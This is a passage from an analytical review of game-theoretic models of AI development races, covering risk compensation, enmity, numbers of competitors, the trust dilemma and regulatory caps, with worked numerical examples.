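| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if level, both deploy the strongest | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both deploy the strongest version they can | 17.1% |
| 10% | Both deploy the strongest version they can | 10.7% |
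| 6% | Both deploy the strongest version they can | 6.4% |

Reducing the risk from 22 to 16 per cent makes the race more than four times as dangerous. Further safety research reduces the total risk only when both states already deploy their strongest versions, and even at 6 per cent the race is more dangerous than it was at 22 per cent.

The change at 16 per cent also shows how a laggard can influence a leader. The leader deploys the strongest version because the laggard is now willing to gamble. If the laggard still waited, the leader would prefer the weaker version.

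The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since the jumps are so large partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. With a continuous choice, a small improvement in safety would normally change behaviour only slightly, and the total risk would rise less abruptly or, as in Polborn's linear case, not at all.

Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, so making it safer is less likely to lead them to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a modest safety improvement until it is part of a larger one. To follow that advice, researchers would need to know how close states are to deploying the technology. Withholding a useful precaution is a serious mistake if states were about to deploy the technology anyway.

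### Whose technology can cause the disaster

The models differ on laggards because they rest on different assumptions about when a laggard's technology becomes dangerous. In Polborn's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's, danger depends on how advanced the leading technology is, so a follower can add to it only by taking the lead. In the 2013 model, a team can cause a disaster only by winning. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, danger depends on the gap between what a state deploys and what it understands, so the same version of the technology carries an 11 per cent risk when the laggard deploys it and a 1 per cent risk when the leader does.

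Who bears the added risk depends partly on how safety knowledge spreads. In the pacing game, one threshold applies to both firms, as if each could use all existing safety research. This assumption is reasonable if researchers publish their methods and a follower can adopt the leader's precautions along with its technology, but less so if the follower copies or steals the technology without learning how to control it. Stafford and colleagues point out that pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. Such accidents depend on a laboratory's own precautions, so a programme can cause one without being the most advanced in the world.

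If followers can cause a disaster, the pacing equilibrium looks much less safe. The follower's race to catch up, which is harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's model, could become the most dangerous phase, and the leader would still be exposed to that danger while it waited. The leader might do better to share its safety knowledge, but because of risk compensation, this could also encourage the follower to deploy something it would otherwise have avoided.

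Stafford and colleagues' model implies that outsiders could reduce the risk from a frustrated laggard that is about to gamble, either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader move so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But helping a laggard that has already given up could lead it to gamble. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce the enmity, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

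### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, offers some evidence on how people respond to their position in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

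An unsafe choice moved a player forward faster and earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafely. Only a winning or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race.

Participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The difference between the lowest level and each higher level was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation. The main analysis of position covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

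In the versions of the analysis that estimate one overall effect, an unsafe choice by the opponent more than doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round. The effect of a player's position in the race is much less clear. In the version where it is statistically significant, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe 58 per cent of the time, one step of lead would lower that to about 51 per cent.

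If the player's last choice had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and each step of lead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by roughly 20 per cent. In the two simpler versions, which estimate a single effect of position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level. The paper's title therefore claims more than the analysis supports.

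Part of the difficulty is that unsafe choices themselves put players ahead. Pham and colleagues calculate from the same experiment that winners made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a lead could separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put players ahead.

Even a clear effect would not have to come from a fear of falling behind, because the rules alone gave leaders a reason to be careful and gave players with no chance of catching up a reason to be unsafe. Those players could not suffer a setback, so they earned 1.4 units more by being unsafe, at no risk. For a player certain to win a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, each unsafe choice reduced the expected value of the prize by 6 units.

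The language models that Pham and colleagues tested are no more consistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it acted unsafely more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent).

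These races cannot show whether people would take the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe, because a laggard's unsafe choices could not hurt anyone. A test would need a laggard who knows that their unsafe choices could destroy the leader's earnings as well as their own.

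## How differing valuations change the risk

Rivals may disagree about what winning is worth, how bad a rival's victory would be, or how bad a catastrophe would be. The valuation of winning, π, combines all three:

π = (value of winning − value of losing safely) / (value of losing safely − value of catastrophe).

If a player values winning at 1, losing safely at 0 and catastrophe at −10, its π is 0.1. If it comes to see catastrophe as twice as bad (−20), π falls to 0.05. If it instead comes to see a rival's victory as half as bad as catastrophe (−5), π rises to 1.2. Enmity raises π so much because it widens the gap between winning and losing while narrowing the gap between losing and catastrophe. With both changes, π would be 0.4, so the added enmity would outweigh the added fear.

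### Compton and the burning atmosphere

In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the oceans. Compton at first thought that no victory could justify any risk of ending mankind (π = 0), which Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call an "extreme position". He later accepted a small risk.

Compton did not act on it. According to the magazine Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer decided they had to continue because German scientists might be building the same weapon, and they tried to quantify the danger as they worked. Compton then set his limit of about three in a million. Polborn thinks most people would accept some risk if the terms were good enough, and compares them to workers who take a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay.

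If giving up the bomb had meant certain defeat and building it certain victory, a player whose limit was a risk of three in a million would have a π of about 0.000003. If the bomb raised the chance of victory by only 10 percentage points, π would be about 0.00003. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the danger at the time was perhaps 1 per cent. To accept that risk even for certain victory, a player would need a π of 0.01, more than 3,000 times the first figure. We therefore can't infer much about how badly someone wanted to win from their decision to go ahead unless we also know what risk they believed they were taking. The physicists' beliefs varied. Hans Bethe was convinced that there was no danger, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that the chance was 10 per cent.

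In Polborn's model, even a π of three in a million is enough to make a player match a reckless rival. If Germany had been about to test an equally powerful bomb, Compton's limit would not have held Compton back, because an American test would have added no danger. Such a limit restrains only a player that would otherwise go further than anyone else.

### Why the most eager player decides

In the restriction model, only the highest valuation in the race determines which common levels of looseness are equilibria. To prove this, suppose that all N players share a looseness of x, and that player i considers moving to a higher level, y. The move changes its probability of winning safely by

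G = [1 − F(y)] × y^α / [(N − 1)x^α + y^α] − [1 − F(x)] / N

and raises the probability of catastrophe by

R = F(y) − F(x).

The player gains if π_i × G is greater than R. All the players start from the same level, so G and R are the same for each. If G is zero or negative, nobody gains by moving. If G is positive, π_i × G is largest for the player with the highest π, so if that player does not gain, nobody does. This holds for every y above x. Nobody gains by being the only one to tighten their limits either. A common level is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the player with the highest π does not gain by exceeding it.

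For two developers with the risk and decisiveness of the running example, the best equilibrium has a risk of π / (4 + 3π), where π is the higher of their valuations. Two developers with a π of 0.05 would face a risk of 1.2 per cent. If one of them had a π of 0.4 instead, the risk would be 7.7 per cent, the same as if both did. The cautious developer would still match its rival, even though its expected payoff would fall from 0.013 to −0.054.

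Lowering the cautious developer's π from 0.05 to 0.005 would not change the risk, but lowering the eager developer's π from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce it to 4.3 per cent. In this model, making the most cautious developers fear catastrophe more does not reduce the risk.

### When keeping up costs money

This result does not hold with direct costs, because a much less eager player may then stay behind the leader. Polborn reports no figures for this case, so the figures below again come from solving the running example, with a price of 0.5 per unit of looseness and valuations of 0.4 and 0.05.

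Let x be the leader's looseness and z the rival's. Each developer stops where the benefit of another unit equals its cost:

rival: 0.05 × (1 − x) × x / (x + z)² = 0.5

leader: 0.4 × (1 − x) × z / (x + z)² = 1.5 + 0.4 × x / (x + z).

The left-hand side of each equation is the value of a better chance of winning. The right-hand side is the price plus, only in the leader's equation, the catastrophe loss. The solution is the levels given earlier, about 0.046 for the leader and 0.020 for the rival.

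The table keeps the leader's valuation at 0.4 and varies the rival's.

| Rival's π | Risk if looseness is free | Risk at a price of 0.5 | Rival's looseness at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7.7% | 5.6% | 0.056 |
| 0.10 | 7.7% | 5.5% | 0.047 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.002 |

When looseness has a cost, a more cautious rival does make the race safer. The rival invests less, so the leader is already likely to win and has less to gain from each further step. When the rival's π is 0.05, the leader wins 69 per cent of the time if there is no catastrophe, and its expected payoff is 0.196, compared with 0.106 against an equally eager rival. Real developers spend heavily on capability, so this version is probably closer to their position than the one in which looseness is free. It suggests that caution among less eager developers has some value, though it lowers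 their own chance of winning.

### When the disagreement is about the danger

The proof also requires the players to agree on the danger. If they disagree, the most optimistic belief has the same effect as the most eager valuation. Suppose that two developers both have a π of 0.4 and looseness is free again, but one thinks each unit of looseness is half as dangerous as the other thinks it is. The optimist will choose a looseness of 0.154, where it thinks the risk is 7.7 per cent. Its rival will follow, although it thinks the risk there is 15.4 per cent.

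This can happen even when nobody cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can start the same initiative alone. Each makes its own imperfect estimate of the initiative's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of misjudging it as good, the probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

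1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four agents does about 50 per cent of the time. The average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but whether any agent goes ahead depends on the highest estimate.

One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

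Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent should estimate the initiative's value as if its own estimate were the highest. If likely values centre on zero and have the same spread as the errors in the estimates, two agents should each go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only when it is above 1. The same advice would make sense for a developer that finds it is less worried than all its rivals. It would help less in a race, because an unusually high valuation of winning need not be a mistake. A developer that corrected its beliefs might still want the prize enough to take more risk than the others.

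### A loss that everyone shares

At the frontier of Polborn's model, greater fear of catastrophe makes a player more careful. Tan argues that it has no such effect on two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, and S the share of the value that goes to the player that comes second. The payoffs are

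leader = q(1 − S)V − (1 − q)D − I

follower = qSV − (1 − q)D.

The expected catastrophe loss, (1 − q)D, cancels out, so leading is better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)q], however large D is.

In an invented example, AGI is worth 2, costs 1 to deploy and has an 85 per cent chance of being safe. A catastrophe costs each player 10, and the follower gets no share of AGI's value. The leader's expected payoff is 1.7 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.8, and the follower's is −1.5. Both lose, but the leader loses 0.7 less. If a catastrophe cost 20, the payoffs would be −2.3 and −3, and the difference would still be 0.7.

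Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the suicide region. In the example, leading is better than following once V passes 1.18, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 2.94. At a catastrophe cost of 20, the upper limit rises to 4.71 and the lower one does not change. Tan leaves players with unequal losses to future research, but the inequality would not alter the comparison between leading and following, because each player compares two of its own payoffs and both include its own loss.

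The cancellation fails if a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, D × (q_self − q_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the player in the example believes that its rival's AGI has only an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the value at which it prefers to lead falls from 1.18 to 0.59. If the catastrophe cost is 20, that value falls to zero. A worse catastrophe therefore gives such a player more reason to hurry. Both rivals can believe that their own AGI would be safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

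Tan therefore expects little benefit from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger. It might convince the players that D is larger. But unless it also changed the rewards for moving first, they would not slow down, and those that trusted themselves more than their rivals would speed up.

### When fear makes pausing rational

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about two states that seek superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety, which carries no risk. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The value of losing safely depends on the winner's advantage and is 0 in the harshest case.

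Racing also raises a state's chance of winning. In the harshest case, with low uncertainty about who will win, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of victory by about 4.5. If P is the probability that its rival would win when both choose the same policy, the formulas in the paper's appendix then give these conditions:

- a state pauses alongside a paused rival if C is above 5.18P − 1
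- a state pauses even against a racing rival if C is above 19.73P − 1.

A state that would probably lose has more to gain from racing, so only the risk of a worse catastrophe would deter it. These two conditions produce the paper's four worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both race or both pause. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the conditions to three pairs of states.

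| Stronger state's chance if both act alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The figure of 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. The surveys do not establish exactly 15 per cent, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, two equal states could both pause once C exceeded 2.9, instead of 1.6. The threshold moves so little because, in this model, racing at a lower risk also brings a smaller gain in speed.

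The model's definition of a pause matters more. If both states pause, one still wins and obtains superintelligence safely, so two equal states each have an expected payoff of 0.5. A real moratorium might leave both without superintelligence. If they valued that outcome no more than losing to a rival that obtains it safely, neither would keep to the moratorium unless C exceeded 5.7. The model may therefore overstate how easy a moratorium is to sustain.

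### Whether restraint prevents anything

The two conclusions differ because the papers make different assumptions about whether one player's restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses while an equally matched rival races reduces the risk from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the careful state may still win. If the rival pauses, pausing too reduces the risk from about 12 per cent to zero. A player that can reduce the risk has a reason to care how bad the catastrophe would be.

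Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He argues that in a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war does deter a first strike, because waiting preserves the peace. When the follower gets no share, his threshold for a first strike has the same formula as the threshold above which deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself, and the two cases differ only in the consequence of waiting.

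In the invented example, both players get 0 if neither deploys. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the one that succeeds has the cost deducted from its payoff.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1.50 |
| Try to deploy | −0.80 | −1.15 |

Throughout the suicide region, holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, because deploying there always means an expected loss. A player should try to deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than about 70 per cent likely to do so. If the loss from a catastrophe were 20, that threshold would rise to 87 per cent. A worse catastrophe does deter players, except those that are certain their rival will try to deploy.

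A state that fears extinction may still build a superintelligence if it thinks a rival's building one is the greater risk. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese control and a loss of control as equally disastrous. A state that puts its own survival first will therefore build the superintelligence. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, restraint would be the better choice.

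Tan's premise fits the last stage of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy and nobody can stop it. It fits less well when both sides are years from success and can watch each other. Competitors already in a race may still be able to slow down, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a high enough hazard rules out racing altogether.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the public argument about AI races depends on this same premise, since it is about whether the races resemble a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers restraint if the other shows it and racing if the other races. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium only in the trust dilemma.

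Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that one model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm, H. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival comes first with a probability u of less than one half. Racing is a prisoner's dilemma if

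(0.5 − u) × (A − B) > H,

and a trust dilemma if H is larger.

With A = 10, B = 2 and u = 0.2, accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 2.4. A harm of 3 would deter the country from accelerating, but a harm of 1 would not. If the rival is already accelerating, the country gains 2.4 by accelerating too, however large the harm, because the harm will occur either way. Tan's cancellation therefore holds only for a country whose rival is racing. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins rather than during one.

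In a version with many rounds, the countries also earn returns before AGI arrives, and these can keep them from accelerating even when H is small. If H is 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace will do the same if this earns it at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs at least 1.4 more.

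Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and mention this as a limitation. If the payoffs differ, a form of Polborn's result returns. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the harm outweighs the gain for both countries, so a country that expects a harm of 1 can rule out this equilibrium even if the other expects a harm of 100.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Those who favour racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival might attack to prevent its development, losing control of the superintelligence would be disastrous, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that any non-negligible probability of these outcomes would lead both the United States and China to prefer that neither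 build it. This doesn't follow, because a small probability of disaster can still be worth accepting for a large enough benefit.

They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, so even weak verification would be enough. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one half. The case for tolerating weak verification therefore depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race, which supporters of racing dispute.

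*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the website LessWrong, gives a more precise condition. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone wins W if its AI is safe and loses D if it is not. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if the probability of catastrophe is above

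W / (W + D).

Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right if doom were only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival. The severity of that loss still affects how much trust the players need. If the risk of doom is 15 per cent, winning is worth 1, doom is worth −10 and a rival's victory is worth −1, a player should hold back when it is at least 57 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. If a rival's victory is worth −5 instead, the player needs to be at least 80 per cent confident. In Polborn's model, enmity also changes the best equilibrium, because somebody wins the contest however careful the players are. An agreement that stops the contest would therefore reduce the influence of enmity more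 than one that only makes the contest safer.

All these conditions depend on what governments believe about the danger, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that concern is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, 61 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI threatens humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park. But a mutual pause requires both states to fear a catastrophe enough to keep to it, so growing alarm among researchers and the public makes a pause more likely only if it reaches the less worried government.

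## How the number of competitors changes the risk

In Polborn's 2025 model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two players and falls as others join. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and others, the risk rises with the number of firms. The models differ mainly in how adding competitors changes the cost of going slightly further.

### Why two can be the worst number

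Polborn argues that adding competitors does not weaken the deterrent against causing a catastrophe, because a frontier player that causes one dies however many others die with it. By contrast, when many factories share a lake, each suffers only a small part of the damage from its own waste, so each pollutes more as their number grows.

More competitors reduce the reward for loosening safety further. At α = 3, a player that loosens by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by 0.75 of a percentage point against one equally loose rival, but by only 0.27 of a point against nine. Its loss in a catastrophe, 1 + π/N, hardly changes, falling from 1.05 to 1.01 at π = 0.1.

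If danger rises in a straight line, the lowest risk at which no small step pays is

risk = απ(N − 1) / [N² + Nπ + απ(N − 1)].

At π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives 6.7 per cent for two players, 6.1 for three, 4.5 for five and 2.6 for ten.

Polborn proves the result only for π ≤ 1. The loss in a catastrophe includes π/N, the prize a player could expect if everyone survived, which shrinks as more players join. When π is large enough, this drop outweighs the smaller reward. According to the formula, a third player raises the risk if π is above 1, and a fourth raises it if π is above 5.

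Polborn considers the condition mild, but it is less mild for enemies, since an enmity of only 0.5 gives π = 1. At an enmity of 0.9 (π = 9) and α = 1, the risk rises from 29 per cent with two players to 34 per cent with four. With ten players it is 30 per cent, still higher than with two.

The result also assumes that newcomers are no more eager than the existing players. In Polborn's model the most eager player determines the risk, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody very eager. With α = 3 and two players at π = 0.1, a third player raises the risk if its π is above about 0.11. Ten players are as dangerous as those two if the most eager of the ten has a π of about 0.21.

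### When a large step pays

Polborn's formula can underestimate the risk in larger contests because it accounts only for small changes in a player's looseness. For example, when ten players with π = 0.1 and α = 3 are all at the predicted risk of 2.6 per cent, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A player that doubles its looseness doubles the risk but raises its chance of winning to 47 per cent. Its expected payoff improves from −0.016 to −0.007, so the predicted outcome is not an equilibrium.

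The table compares the formula with the best equilibrium when players consider steps of every size. The corrected figures for that equilibrium come from solving Polborn's full equilibrium condition numerically and do not appear in his paper.

| Players | Formula, α = 3 | Best equilibrium, α = 3 | Formula, α = 30 | Best equilibrium, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
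| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The risk is still highest with two players in both contests, but adding players reduces it less than Polborn's figures suggest. At α = 30, going from two players to ten lowers the risk by 7 percentage points instead of 21. In a contest this decisive, one of ten players at the predicted 21.1 per cent could raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent by loosening safety by a further tenth.

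If danger does not rise linearly with looseness, even the ordering may not hold. In an invented example, π is 0.1 and α is 10. Looseness up to 1 is safe, and any level above 1, up to the ceiling of 2, carries a 6 per cent risk. With two players at the safe limit, each has a payoff of 0.050 and would get 0.034 by going to the ceiling alone, so both stay. With ten, each has a payoff of only 0.010 and would get 0.033 by going to the ceiling alone, so the safe equilibrium disappears. The only equilibrium in which all ten choose the same level is then at the ceiling.

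A player that goes from an equal chance of winning to near certainty gains about half of the prize when there are two players, but about nine-tenths when there are ten. Polborn assumes that risk rises continuously, but replacing the jump in risk with a steep continuous rise has the same effect. His proof that extra players never increase the risk covers only small steps, so it does not apply to such cases. The claim is more likely to hold for dangers that grow steadily than for those that rise suddenly and then level off.

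### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

In the budget-share model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the probability of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

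The model also has a critical market size, above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. They race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the probability of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is below or above the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few competitors, firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as capability, and the risk may fall. Above the critical size, the extra resources make doom more likely.

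An invented example, simpler than the published model, reproduces this pattern. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed. The more it spends on speed, the sooner it is likely to reach AGI, and if it gets there first, the probability of doom is x. Winning safely is worth π = 0.4, losing safely 0 and doom −1. The firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Firm i's expected payoff is then

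[x_i × (π − (1 + π)x_i) − sum of rivals' x_j²] / (d + sum of all firms' x),

where d is the discount rate divided by the yearly rate at which a firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. The numerator is what the firm expects from its own success, minus the doom it expects from its rivals. The denominator accounts for how long everyone has to wait.

In the table, a firm with few resources (d = 1) would need 20 years on average to reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. A firm with ten times the resources (d = 0.1) would need two years.

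| Firms | Risk of doom, few resources | Risk of doom, ten times the resources | A firm's expected payoff once AGI arrives, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0% | 13.2% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 15.5% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 15.7% | 17.9% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 20.0% | −0.17 |

The critical size here lies between two and three firms. Two firms benefit on average when AGI arrives, so impatience gives them a reason to hurry. Extra resources bring AGI so soon that impatience matters less, and the firms become more careful. Three or more firms lose on average when AGI arrives, so each has a reason to delay it. With extra resources, a firm that slows down delays AGI by less, so this reason for caution weakens.

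The example also separates the effect of more firms from the effect of more money. If ten firms split the total budget of the two better-funded firms, they spend more of it on speed. The risk then rises from 13.2 to 18.6 per cent, and the average wait for AGI falls from 7.6 to 5.4 years.

An extra competitor does not necessarily raise the risk if it behaves differently from the rest. According to UChicago Harris, the model supports a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it would be a safer route to AGI and would encourage private firms to be more careful. In the invented example, adding a third developer with the same resources that always keeps its speed share at 5 per cent lowers the risk from 13.2 to 12.3 per cent. But the private firms become slightly less careful, raising their speed shares from 13.2 to 13.7 per cent. The risk falls only because the cautious developer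 might reach AGI first, so a government project would achieve little in this example if it were too slow to have a real chance of doing so.

### Who counts the danger of the next step

A frontier player in Polborn's model takes into account all of the danger that its next step adds, however many rivals it has. In the invented budget example, by contrast, a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm reaches AGI first, which happens with probability 1/N when there are N equal firms. If all of them become slightly less careful, each firm takes into account only 1/N of the resulting increase in risk, the part that comes from its own victory. UChicago Harris's account of the published model refers to the firm that "brought about doom", which suggests that the danger there comes from a particular firm's AGI rather than from a frontier that all firms share.

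The running example, with π = 0.4 and α = 1, makes it possible to change this assumption alone. If only the winner's technology can cause a catastrophe, a player's loss from a further unit of danger is (1 + π)/N instead of 1 + π/N. The reward for going further also shrinks as others join, but more slowly than this loss. The odds of catastrophe (its probability divided by the probability of survival) become

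απ(N − 1) / [N(1 + π)],

which rise with N. The table also covers separate, independent critical levels.

| Players | One shared critical level | Only the winner's technology is dangerous | Separate critical levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 20.5% | 28.8% |

The preferences and the contest are the same in every column, so the opposite trends come only from differences in whose technology can cause the catastrophe. With separate critical levels, each player becomes more careful as others join, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises. Similarly, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if each lab's frontier carries a fixed hazard, labs can put less into research as others join while the total risk grows.

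The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is one of those in which extra competitors usually raise the risk. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so with n teams, a team that doesn't know anyone's capability gives the danger from its own AI only 1/n of its full weight. Unlike in Polborn's contest, its gain from a small cut in safety doesn't shrink as the number of teams grows. At an enmity of 1 and a capability range (μ) of 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. When capabilities are public, the probability for the same numbers of teams rises from 67 to 83 and then 91 per cent, because the gap between the two best teams is usually smaller when there are more teams.

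Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless. But the risk rises again as more teams join, because even fairly strong teams then expect to lose unless they take risks. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a risk of 4.7 per cent with two teams, 3.1 with three, 4.0 with five and 34 with ten.

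These differences affect whether mergers reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number, and think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. Polborn concludes that a diversity of developers is not necessarily harmful. In the running example with a shared critical level, merging three developers into two raises the risk from 7.3 to 7.7 per cent, and only merging the last two removes it. With separate critical levels, every merger reduces the risk.

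Nobody knows whether the most advanced AI systems share a critical level, but Polborn's conclusion holds only if they almost certainly do. If the developers in the running example are unsure, each chooses the same looseness as before in the best equilibrium, because the next step is equally hazardous for the developer in either case. Adding a third developer then lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points if the critical level is shared and raises it by 5.5 points if the levels are separate. On balance, the third developer therefore raises the risk if the probability of separate levels is above about 7 per cent. For an increase from two developers to ten, the threshold is about 24 per cent.

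## What regulation does in these models

A regulator's limit holds whether or not it suits the developers, unlike a limit they set for themselves. The running example, with two developers, π = 0.4 and looseness that costs nothing, shows that the rule's effect depends heavily on whom it covers. The figures given here for that example come from solving the model with a rule added and are not Polborn's.

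### A cap, with and without an exemption

With no rule, the best equilibrium has a risk of 7.7 per cent. If a regulator caps looseness at 0.03, both developers go up to the cap, because each wants to loosen further at any shared level below 0.077, and the risk is 3 per cent. A looser cap of 0.10 would not change the best equilibrium, but it would remove every equilibrium with a risk above 10 per cent. Without a cap, the equilibrium risk can be as high as 90 per cent.

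Now exempt one developer. The other stays at 0.03, and the exempt developer loosens until the value of a better chance of winning no longer covers the added danger:

0.4 × [(1 − x) × 0.03 / (x + 0.03)² − x / (x + 0.03)] = 1.

The solution is x = 0.064, so the risk is 6.4 per cent. The one-sided cap achieves a little over a quarter as much as the common cap.

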